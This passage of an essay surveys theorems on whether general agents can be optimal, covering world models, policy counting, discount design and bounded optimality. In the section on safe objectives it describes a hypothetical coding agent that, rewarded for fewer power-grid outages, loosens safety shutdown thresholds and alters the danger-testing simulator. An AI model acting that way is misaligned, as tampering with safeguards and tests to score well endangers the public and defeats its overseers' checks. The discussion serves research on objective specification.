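*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their choices and to environments they can only partly observe. For randomizing agents that can see the state, the proof requires δ to be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to decide which side of each bet to aim for always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing about the lever. Below that limit, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of 201 steps, the error bound is 0.079,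 compared with 0.053 for an agent that doesn't randomize.

Richens and colleagues need only a small set of goals for their proof, and their experiments recovered accurate models from agents that often failed badly. This weakens the objection that the goals are really questions about probabilities, so an agent that handles them well must unsurprisingly know the answers. A more serious limitation is the assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other, which means it can undo every mistake. This rules out the two doors and Pitis's cliff, where the walker can never climb back up.

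Within these limits, the theorem means that a general agent can't avoid learning. It sets a minimum on what the agent must know but doesn't limit how well the agent can act, so it doesn't rule out an optimal agent. Planning can still be hard when the agent knows the model. The water company could know every pump's exact chance of failure and still be unable to work out where to send its crew.

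## Do complex preferences make suboptimality unavoidable?

Pitis's conjecture blames suboptimality on the complexity of general-purpose preferences, not just on the difficulty of planning. It could mean at least three things:

- No agent is optimal for every task in every world, so every agent is suboptimal for some task.
- For some preferences, every agent of a given size is suboptimal.
- No physically possible agent is optimal for the preferences that matter in the actual world.

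The example of the two identical doors proves the first claim, since whichever door an agent opens is the wrong one in one of the two worlds. But this claim is very weak. Failing in some worlds doesn't make an agent defective, just as a key that fits one lock perfectly isn't defective because it fails in every other lock. A counting argument proves the second claim. Pitis is writing about the preferences of real agents, so he needs the third claim, which nobody has proved.

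### Counting policies

Suppose an agent has two possible actions in each of 1,000 states. A deterministic policy picks one action for each state, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, such policies. Each is the only optimal policy for the reward function that gives 1 for that policy's action in each state and 0 for the other action. The policy earns 1 at every step, and any other policy earns less when it starts in a state where the two differ.

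Now suppose that an agent's program and memory have to fit in 500 bits. There are only 2⁵⁰⁰ ways to fill 500 bits, so on given hardware such agents can follow at most 2⁵⁰⁰ different policies. Therefore, at most one in 2⁵⁰⁰ of these reward functions has an optimal agent of this size.

Adding memory stops being enough as the number of pumps grows. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the observable universe could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too. With 400 pumps, the water company's problem has 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ states. Even with only two choices in each state, an arbitrary policy needs one bit per state, which is more than the universe could store by either estimate.

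However, the information can be outside the agent. If a sign in every state showed the rewarded action, an agent that followed the signs would be optimal for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ reward functions with almost no memory. The argument also includes mistakes in states the agent will never enter, and a water company will only ever be in a tiny fraction of its 10¹²⁰ states.

More importantly, nearly all of the reward functions in the argument are patternless lists. Nearly all possible 300-page books are also random strings of letters, but we can't conclude from this that the books in a library are. People's preferences aren't a random sample of the possible ones either. Someone who likes a warm house on Monday usually likes it on Tuesday too, so a short rule covers a great many states.

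### Agents smaller than their world

According to the AI safety research institute MIRI (2018), an agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it and think through the consequences of every course of action. Real agents are smaller than their environments. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that in many problems the world is so much larger than the agent that the agent can't represent the best action for every state. The agent should therefore keep adjusting an approximate policy to its current surroundings instead of settling on one permanently.

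*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by placing the agent inside its environment. The environment is a computer with unlimited memory. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite patch of the grid, so the environment is always larger than the agent.

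Such an agent can't produce every possible behaviour. For example, if it has 10 internal states and its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 10 steps and then repeat itself. It therefore can't keep pressing a button exactly once every 11 steps.

Even in a big world, this limit makes the agent suboptimal only when the preferences depend on more of the world than the agent can keep track of. They may not require pressing a button every 11 steps, and if they do, a clock on the wall would help. A thermostat is much smaller than the house it heats, but it can be optimal for someone who cares only that the heating is on below 18 degrees and off above.

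Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent does worse if it stops learning, but only for an objective of their own, called *interactivity*:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future, given the past)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, and in the second term the program can also read the past behaviour. Interactivity is high when the future is complicated but follows from the past. Suppose the future lasts 1,000 steps, with one bit of behaviour at each step:

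| Behaviour | K(future) | K(future, given the past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press the same button | Small | Small | About 0 |
| Copy 1,000 new coin tosses | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 0 |
| Replay 1,000 old coin tosses | About 1,000 | Small | About 1,000 |

The last agent has to remember the old tosses, which shows why memory limits interactivity.

The result about learning follows almost directly from the definition. Nobody can compute K in general, so the paper uses prediction errors instead. Interactivity is then the error of a predictor that has stopped learning minus the error of one that keeps learning. If the agent's own predictor stops learning, the two errors are equal and interactivity is zero. This result has no bearing on an agent whose only goal is to keep a house warm.

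Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity can learn any behaviour at or below that level, including behaviour that maximizes reward. Even if they are right, someone would still have to show that the best behaviour for real preferences lies above every finite agent's level.

### Small failures on long tasks

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove a theorem under the heading "General agents are not universal". The heading suggests that every general agent must fail at something, but the theorem assumes that the agent already does. Its assumptions are:

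- The environment meets the same conditions as in the world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues, including that the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent chooses without randomness, on the basis of its goal and the current state alone.
- For at least one achievable goal, the agent's chance of success is lower than the best possible chance.
- Goals can be as long as one likes.

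The theorem then implies that for every failure rate δ between 0 and 1, there is a goal for which the agent's chance of success is less than 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

One such goal requires the agent to achieve the goal it is bad at N times in a row, returning to the starting point between attempts. If the agent's chance of succeeding once is (1 − g) times the best possible, its chance of succeeding all N times is at most (1 − g)ᴺ times the best possible.

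| Shortfall on one attempt, g | Repetitions until below half the best chance | Repetitions until below a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,302 |
| 1 in a million | 693,147 | 2.3 million |

The theorem shows that a suboptimal agent can't stay close to optimal on every goal when goals can be arbitrarily long. It doesn't rule out optimal agents, because they have no shortfall to multiply.

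The proof also needs the agent to handle each repetition exactly as it would handle the goal on its own, an assumption the theorem doesn't state. The agent knows its whole goal, so it could behave differently when asked for 69 successes than when asked for one. The collapse also depends on all-or-nothing scoring. If each success earned a separate reward, an agent that succeeded 99% as often as possible would earn 99% of the best total, however many rounds there were.

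Lu and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent can still be optimal or nearly optimal for particular goals. In one experiment, their agent had an incomplete model of a maze with 625 squares, and they tested which parts of the model were accurate. When they put a key and a door where the model had passed the test, the agent consistently took near-optimal routes. When they put a pen and paper where the model had failed, it often got stuck in loops.

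### Complicated preferences and hard problems

Preferences can be complicated because they take a long time to state, or because the best policy is hard to work out. Neither implies the other:

| | Easy to optimize | Hard to optimize |
|---|---|---|
| **Short to state** | Get the most out of one pump | Win at chess |
| **Long to state** | Take the favoured action in each of 1,000 states | Seat 300 wedding guests according to how each pair gets on |

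Each patternless reward function in the counting argument takes 1,000 bits to state, but anyone who has the list only needs to follow it. The aim of chess can be stated in one sentence, but nobody knows how to play perfectly. The wedding planner has to ask about 44,850 pairs of guests and then solve a hard puzzle.

In a small world, even elaborate preferences are easy to satisfy. A food critic might need a whole book to explain her views on soup, but if the menu has only two soups, she only has to choose between them. Extra demands can also make a problem easier. Finding the shortest tour of Sweden's towns was very hard, but a traveller who insists on visiting them in alphabetical order only has to sort a list.

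Broad preferences are a better argument for Pitis's conjecture than complex ones. Someone who cares about many things, including a little about winning at chess, isn't strictly optimal unless she plays chess perfectly. If she had a 99.9% chance of getting each of 1,000 independent parts of her life exactly right, she would have only a 37% chance of getting them all right, even if each part were simple. But most of the mistakes might be trivial, and the parts may not be independent, since one good method can solve many problems.

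### How many bits does a safe objective need?

Preferences that are long to state cause trouble when one agent has to tell another what it wants. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on how much a designer has to communicate. The designer's true reward function gives each outcome a score from −1 to 1. The agent receives only a proxy for it, but knows its environment perfectly and finds the policy that is best for the proxy. For the average true reward to reach a safety threshold V, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward function:

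bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

Here ε measures how well an agent does by maximizing a reward function chosen without any knowledge of the true one. It is the average true reward of the best such choice, plus half the standard deviation. The quantity p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments. The outcome used is the one for which this average is highest.

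The factor 1/p is there because some plans will turn out to be impossible. If each item in a shop has a 1% chance of being in stock, someone sending a friend there has to name about 100 acceptable items instead of one. The expression in brackets grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out one acceptable item.

With V = 0.5, the bound can be tiny or enormous:

| ε | p | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
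| 0.001 | 1 | 4 bits |
| 0.001 | 1 in a billion | 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte |
| 2^(−8 trillion) | 1 in a billion | 4 × 10²¹ bits, or 500 million terabytes |

Marklund and colleagues have something like the last row in mind, and one of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. An outcome in this example is a record of everything the agent will observe. They estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a plan might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. An agent that the proxy rewards for fewer outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and then alter the simulator that tests for danger. Designers can't list all such tricks in advance, though they can rule out each one they notice.

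The bound is this large only if acceptable outcomes are extremely rare and have little in common. The theorem assumes that one outcome's reward gives no information about any other's, so the designer's preferences have as little pattern as those in the counting argument. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share a reward, but they still treat the groups as unrelated and leave more realistic generalization to future work.

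Human preferences probably aren't like this. A brain has at most about 10¹⁵ synapses. If each stores a few bits, preferences that exist entirely in one brain take less than about 10¹⁶ bits to describe, far fewer than the 4 × 10²¹ in the last row. What a person would want after reflection may depend on facts her brain doesn't yet contain, but a capable agent could learn many of those facts without her help.

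The theorem's agent optimizes perfectly, so the theorem also isn't about agents that are too limited to optimize. The agent goes wrong only because the preferences belong to someone else, who has to communicate them. An agent with its own preferences doesn't have to communicate them. The result matters more for artificial agents, because Pitis assumes that their preferences come from a designer. Such an agent might be suboptimal by the designer's standard no matter how well it planned.

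### What a proof would need

Proving the claim about the actual world requires showing that no physical device could carry out the best policy for one specific set of preferences. Counting policies can't show this. If the preferences and the laws of the world have short descriptions, so does an optimal policy, because "maximize this utility in this world" describes it. With unlimited time, a few pages of code could play perfect chess using little memory, by following every possible line of play to the end. This is infeasible because it would take too long, and the counting argument doesn't account for running time.

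Results about computing time don't settle the question either, because they apply to whole families of problems. Nobody has proved that no small, fast program can play perfect chess on the standard board, let alone that none can handle everything a person cares about.

The conjecture is also about whether an optimal agent can exist, not whether anyone could find or recognize one, so an agent that acted optimally by luck would refute it.

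### Problems with no best policy

Some problems have no optimal policy, however capable the agent is. In an example from the philosopher John Pollock, an immortal person owns a bottle of wine that keeps improving. Suppose that drinking it after n years has a utility of 100n/(n + 1), which is 90 after 9 years and 99 after 99 years, and that never drinking it has a utility of 0. Whenever she drinks it, she would have done better to wait another year, but if she always waits, she gets nothing.

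Every policy in this problem is suboptimal, but complex preferences and a lack of intelligence are not the cause. Horizon continuity rules out the example because the utility of waiting n years approaches 100 as n grows, while the utility of waiting forever is 0. It also rules out the saver with no best plan. Discounting removes the difficulty too. If each year's delay multiplies the wine's utility by 0.9, the best plan is to drink it after three years, which gives a utility of 54.7.

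In a different example, which satisfies all seven axioms, someone names any number below 1 and receives that much utility, once. No number is the best one to name, because there is always a larger number below 1. An optimal policy is guaranteed to exist when there are finitely many states and actions, but here there are infinitely many actions. Pitis's theorem about the optimizing MDP requires an optimal policy to exist, so it doesn't apply here.

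Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that in more ordinary planning, such as that of a rover exploring an unknown planet, an agent can't compare plans by their expected values alone, because plans differ in scope and interact with other plans the agent has already adopted. For example, "buy milk and phone a friend" may have a higher expected value than "buy milk" only because it covers more of the day. In *Plans And Decisions* (2005), he concludes that optimal plans can't be defined in a way that makes finding one the aim of rational decision-making.

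This objection is weaker when the agent compares whole policies, which all have the same scope because each covers every state the agent might reach. But the agent then has far more options to consider.

### How close is close enough?

One could accept that agents are strictly suboptimal but argue that a tiny shortfall doesn't matter. If the wine owner waits 99 years, for example, no other plan would do better by as much as 1 unit. Near-optimality would also remove most of Pitis's worry, because under his axioms, the gap between value and utility in a finite problem shrinks to zero as regret approaches zero in every state.

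This reply doesn't work for some problems. If the wine were worth n units after n years, with no upper limit, then for every plan there would be another plan a million units better.

When preferences have no pattern, near-optimality also takes almost as much memory as optimality. With 500 bits, an agent could store the favoured action for 499 of the 1,000 states and use the last bit to record which action is more common among the other 501. It would then be right in at least 750 states. Information theory gives the least memory that any method needs for a typical patternless list:

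| States in which the agent is right | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0 |
| 750 | About 190 |
| 890 | About 500 |
| 990 | About 920 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |

An agent needs much less memory to be near-optimal when the favoured actions follow a pattern. Suppose the favoured action is the same in all but 10 scattered states out of 1,000. An agent that ignores the exceptions is right in 990 states with almost no memory, while recording the exceptions takes about 78 bits. If real preferences are mostly regular with some exceptions, a small agent can get most states right and still be strictly suboptimal.

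However, choosing the best action in 99% of states doesn't guarantee 99% of the best possible value, because one of the remaining states may contain a trap. It is also hard to know how close an agent has come to the best value. The researchers working on the Swedish tour could compare its length with a proven lower bound, but nobody has a comparable bound for everything a person cares about.

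## What should an agent optimize if the optimum is out of reach?

An agent that will never find the optimal policy still has to choose among the policies it can find. Its designer can give it an objective that ranks every policy correctly, or one that suits this agent's limits but would mislead other agents. The designer can also keep the objective and change the standard of success, so that the agent only has to do as well as its hardware allows.

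### Specifying the discount along with the reward

The most direct fix is to give the agent the true recursion, with a reward R and a discount Γ for each action. Value then equals utility for every policy, so the walker with the bad knee would correctly stay on the high path.

White had already proposed specifying tasks this way, with discounts between 0 and 1. In her main example, a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Each step gives a reward of −1, except a successful pickup or drop-off. Turning adds a small penalty, which doubles with a passenger on board. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, rewards after it don't count, so the taxi takes the route to the passenger with the smallest total penalty. It arrives facing the wrong way and ends with a total reward of −8. With a discount of 0.1, later rewards count just enough that the taxi arrives facing a better way, and its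 total is −7.7.

A small error in where the discount applies can make an agent fail at its task. When White attached the discount of 0 to the state of being at the pickup point with a passenger, instead of to the act of picking one up, the taxi never made the delivery. It kept driving back to the pickup point because each return cut off all its future penalties.

White judged the routes by their total reward, so the 0.1 was a design choice that made the taxi plan well and did not describe anyone's preferences. In the cliff example, Γ is part of what the agent's owner wants, so someone has to find out its value. Pitis notes that Γ depends on the length of a time step, just as a yearly interest rate is larger than a monthly one. He suggests asking people about long-run totals instead, which they may find easier to judge than the discount for a single step. In the cliff example, staying high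 forever counts as 2 steps' worth of reward and staying in the middle as 8.

His other suggestion is to use fixed discounts only for small problems. The agent first chooses a goal, such as living on the high path or reaching the low one, by its utility, and then uses a simple MDP to pursue it. This keeps a single γ from distorting the comparison between the two goals, but the designer must still get the goals' utilities right.

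### Keeping γ fixed and adding a running weight

A designer whose software accepts only a fixed γ can get the same result by adding one number to the state. This running weight y starts at 1 and changes after every action:

new y = y × Γ(s, a) / γ

The agent receives yR(s, a) instead of R(s, a). When the MDP multiplies each reward by its usual power of γ, the γs cancel, which leaves the product of the true discounts. For a walker that stays on the high path, with γ = 0.9, R = 25 and Γ = 0.5, the first few steps are:

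| Step | Weight y | Reward yR | Reward after discounting by γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 7.7 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 0.171 | 4.3 | 3.125 |

The last column adds up to 50, the true utility of staying high forever. After the first step, value equals y times utility. Staying high therefore has a value of 27.8 at step 1, but the value of every other plan from that point shrinks in the same proportion, so the agent's choices don't change.

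If no Γ is larger than γ, the weight never exceeds 1 and the rewards stay bounded. This holds for the original cliff with γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.5, the weight on the low path grows by a factor of 1.8 per step, so the rewards (10, 18, 32.4, ...) grow without limit. Their discounted sum is still 100, but algorithms that assume bounded rewards may fail. An occasional large Γ is harmless if smaller ones offset it. In a finite problem, the rewards stay bounded if the product of the Γs around every loop of n steps is at most γⁿ.

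On the modified cliff, where trying to stay high has a discount of 1.2, no permitted γ is large enough. With γ = 0.9, a walker that has stayed high for 20 steps has a weight of about 315 and a reward of nearly 7,900 for the next attempt. The expected utility is still finite.

### Combining objectives that discount differently

The running weight comes from Pitis's 2023 paper, where it helps the person who keeps putting off work because she discounts future play by 0.5 per day and future work by 0.9. If a day of play earns 0.5 and a day of work earns 0.3, her plans score:

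| Plan | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

Pitis proves that no reward based only on the current state and action can consistently combine objectives with different discounts. He assumes that each objective, and the combination, satisfies expected utility theory and dynamic consistency. He also assumes that if two prospects are equally good under every objective, they are equally good under the combination. The method must work for any set of objectives and give each of them some influence. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant, with the same weights in every state.

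Suppose two plans starting tomorrow are equally good for work, but one is better for play. Its advantage is half as large when evaluated today, so the combined discount must be 0.5. If the plans instead differ only in how good they are for work, the same reasoning gives a combined discount of 0.9, which contradicts the first result. Letting the combined discount vary with the state and action doesn't help, because the two objectives require different discounts for the same action in the same state.

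Multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount after every step fixes this by making the weights depend on the past. After a day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Starting work is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so she starts work as planned. The agent needs to remember only one extra number per objective, not its whole history.

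This leaves the combined discount undetermined. Weights of 0.5 and 0.9 with a combined discount of 1 lead to the same choices as weights of 0.556 and 1 with a combined discount of 0.9. But losing one unit of work value tomorrow counts as 0.9 on tomorrow's scale in the first version and 1 in the second. The repair can therefore be used to rank plans from a given point, but it doesn't determine how to compare losses that follow different histories. Pitis calls this a normative question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

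Consistency also means that the first day's preferences permanently control the plan. After ten days, play has less than 0.3% of the weight of work, even if the person still enjoys it as much as before. Pitis proposes a compromise that gives the inherited weights a share η at each step and current preferences the rest. In his example, the person's tastes shift over ten days toward taking a break every ten days. Judged by the first day's preferences, the resulting plan is worth 2.635 with η = 0 and 3.105 with η = 0.9, where the maximum is 3.200. With η = 0.9, she still gets her regular breaks later.

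### Rewards that suit a limited agent

The objective can also be tailored to the agent pursuing it. In 2010 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg argued that a designer should separate their own goal from the agent's reward, and choose whichever reward leads that particular agent to do best by the designer's goal. The goal itself is a good reward for an agent with no limits, but a limited agent may do better with a different one.

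One of their experiments placed a simulated animal in a small grid with two boxes. The designer wanted it to eat as much as possible. In one version the animal lived for 20,000 steps, but food appeared in the boxes only during the second half. An animal rewarded only for eating had no reason to learn about boxes before then. The best reward functions also rewarded the animal for opening boxes, so it already knew how to open them when the food appeared.

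The same idea works on the cliff. Pitis's construction of the optimizing MDP doesn't require the optimal policy. For any policy π, a designer can set

R(s, a) = U(s, aπ) − γE[U(s′, π)]

and value will equal utility for an agent that follows π or departs from it only at the first step. Suppose π is to stay on the current path forever. With γ = 0.9, the rewards are 5 for staying high, −2 for jumping off the high path, 0 for staying in the middle, −10 for jumping off the middle path and 10 for staying low.

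For the walker who can make only one jump, waiting n steps before jumping now has a value of 50 − 52 × 0.9ⁿ. This rises with n, as its utility does, so the walker correctly stays where it is. The new rewards also suit the walker that forgets to jump with some fixed probability:

| Probability of a mistake | Utility | Value, optimizing MDP | Value, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68.0 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
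| 0.5 | 58.0 | 53.5 | 62.2 |
| 0.9 | 46.7 | 0.2 | 42.6 |
| 1 | 50 | −30 | 50 |

The optimizing MDP is more accurate for a reliable walker and much less accurate for an unreliable one. The new rewards still reverse the order of some plans. For example, waiting a step on the high path scores 68 and waiting a step in the middle scores 62.8, although waiting in the middle is better by 1 unit of utility.

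A reward that fits an agent's limits can become harmful when the limits change. With γ = 0.5, the same construction gives the exact utility of every plan open to the one-jump walker on the high path. But if the knee heals, going down to the low path has a value of 38 and staying has a value of 50, so the walker would stay and lose 20 units of utility.

A designer can avoid this by recalculating the rewards as the agent improves. Rewards calculated for a policy of always staying correctly show that jumping off the middle path is an improvement. Once the walker has learned that jump, a second calculation shows that jumping off the high path is worth 70. Each round requires only the utility of the current policy and of single departures from it, which may be easier to judge than the utility of perfect behaviour. However, a designer who already knows R and Γ needs this procedure only to fit software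 that requires a fixed γ.

Rewarding useful steps also carries the risk that Marklund and colleagues describe. An animal that gets enough reward for opening boxes may keep opening them and never eat.

Limited memory is another reason to simplify an objective. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a robot whose utility depends on 20 yes-or-no facts. Storing a separate utility for every combination takes about a million numbers. If each fact contributes independently, 40 numbers are enough. The simpler objective is wrong wherever the facts interact, as when an umbrella matters only if it rains.

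*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* includes a model in which an agent chooses how much noise to allow in its memory. The agent spends money while trying to keep track of an income it can't observe directly. Halving the noise doubles the cost. The ordinary model of partial observation can't describe this choice because it assumes that an agent updates its beliefs perfectly at no cost. The paper's framework also allows variable discounts, so a modeller can represent the agent's true preferences and its limits together.

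### Looking less far ahead

An agent with a poor model of its world may do better by giving less weight to future rewards when it plans. Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis showed this in 2015 using randomly generated MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. The agent estimated transition probabilities from a limited sample and planned with a lower discount factor than the 0.99 used to evaluate its policies. With little data, an intermediate discount factor produced the best policies. The best planning discount factor rose as the data increased.

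They explained the result as a form of overfitting. An agent that knows its immediate rewards and cares only about the next step will choose the same actions whatever it believes about the transitions. The further ahead an agent looks, the more its policy depends on those beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

A simple example shows the trade-off. Route A gives 1 more reward than route B today, and each route has an even chance of leading to a reward of 10 tomorrow. The agent has tried each route once and assumes each will turn out the same way again. With γ = 0.9, it wrongly chooses B whenever B's trial led to the reward of 10 and A's did not, which happens a quarter of the time. With γ = 0, it always chooses A, the better route. After 100 trials of each route, the agent with γ = 0.9 would choose wrongly only about 5% of the time.

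Now suppose B leads to the prize 90% of the time and A only 10%. B is then better by 0.9 × 8 − 1 = 6.2, but the short-sighted agent always chooses A. The far-sighted agent chooses A 19% of the time and loses about 1.2 on average. Ignoring the future helps only if the agent's errors in predicting it matter more than the real differences it would miss.

In these examples, the agent plans with a lower discount factor, but we still measure its success with the original one. Changing γ in the optimizing MDP is different because the rewards change with it to keep the same policy optimal.

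### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), keep the designer's utility function and change what the agent is supposed to achieve. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the best program for its machine:

best program = the program l, among those machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

E is the set of environments the agent might face. V is the expected utility of running the program in those environments, including whatever the agent loses by thinking too long. Their example is a computer with 8 megabytes of memory that plays chess under tournament rules. Perfect play may be impossible for it, but only finitely many programs fit in its memory, so at least one of them has the highest expected score.

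"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" works out the best program for a simple mail-sorting machine, which has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time within ten seconds. The machine can use a fast reader that takes 2 seconds and scores 0.2 on average, a medium one that takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5, or a slow one that takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. The slow reader finishes before the next letter arrives only 30% of the time, so using it alone yields 0.21 on average. The medium reader alone yields 0.25, despite being less accurate.

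In a larger simulation, the machine could choose from 40 readers and run several in turn, keeping the best answer it had when the next letter arrived. At the most productive rate of about six letters a minute, the best sequence of readers did about 7% better than the best single reader on the same hardware.

By this standard, the walker with the bad knee acts optimally if it stays on the high path forever. But the standard doesn't correct a bad objective. If the designer measured success by the optimizing MDP's value, the "best" program for this walker would jump at once.

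Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for more complicated agents. Their weaker version only requires a program to do as well as any other on hard enough problems when it runs on a machine some fixed number of times faster than the other program's. For example, an agent that doesn't know its deadline can run a program designed for a one-second deadline, then one for two seconds, four seconds and so on. By the time it finishes the first program designed for at least t seconds, it has used less than 4t seconds. A machine four times as fast therefore makes up for not knowing the deadline.

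### Who chooses the program?

Finding the best program for a problem can be harder than solving the problem. An agent that has to search for that program needs a good way to search, and then a good way to choose how to search. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could first decide how to think about saving, and before that, how to choose a way of thinking.

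Russell and Subramanian stop the regress by having a designer do the search before the agent starts work. For the mail sorter, a standard algorithm finds the best sequence quickly. They also show how to learn a good sequence from experience. If each learned reader is within 0.01 of the best possible one and the designer's estimate of its quality is off by at most 0.01, the resulting program loses at most 0.03. This is a good answer for simple machines, but the designer of a general-purpose agent is a limited agent too, and may never find the best program.

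The philosopher Jon Elster proposes that an agent stop deliberating at some level and accept a satisfactory option. Thorstad objects that this doesn't explain why stopping there is rational, and that choosing what counts as satisfactory is another decision. Other theorists extend the series of problems indefinitely and look for a solution in the limit, but few real agents face anything like this.

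According to Thorstad, each level is a separate problem with its own best answer. People face only the first few levels because they have no real control over the higher ones, and the best answer to a question about how to deliberate may be not to deliberate at all. The task is therefore not infinite. This doesn't help anyone find the best answer, but a standard can be correct even if it doesn't tell people how to meet it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a similar point about someone who can turn left, turn right, or stop to calculate which is better. If calculating has any downside, taking the better turn right away is better than calculating, although the person may not know which turn that is.

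### Good methods that lead to bad choices

The best program can also produce choices that look irrational. Thorstad's example is a conference guest who books the first room she finds that costs under $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and ends up in a barely acceptable one near her price limit. Her rule may still have been the best way to choose, since comparing every hotel takes time. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes too much effort.

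Simon replied that behaviour is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. On this view, the guest's booking is rational because her method was. Thorstad thinks this counts too much behaviour as rational. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. There is evidence that they sensibly balance the risk of error against the effort of checking, but it would be odd to call the answer itself rational.

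Michael Slote instead relaxed the standard for actions, so that any good enough choice is right. This would also permit a homeowner selling her house to turn down a higher price even when accepting it has no downside for her. It is hard to see why she should refuse the money, which she could at least give away.

Thorstad's own solution is to judge the method and the action separately, each by whether it was the best available. Suppose comparing every hotel would take $40 worth of the guest's time and find her a room that is $15 better on average. The quick rule is then the better method, even if this time it leads her to a room that is $30 worse. We can therefore say without contradiction that her choice of method was rational and her choice of room was irrational.

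This also explains how a bounded-optimal agent can follow a suboptimal policy. Its program is the best one for its machine, but some of the actions the program produces are worse than others the agent could have taken. The agent shouldn't repeat a bad action just because a good program produced it. If the guest notices the better room before she pays, and switching costs nothing, she should take it.
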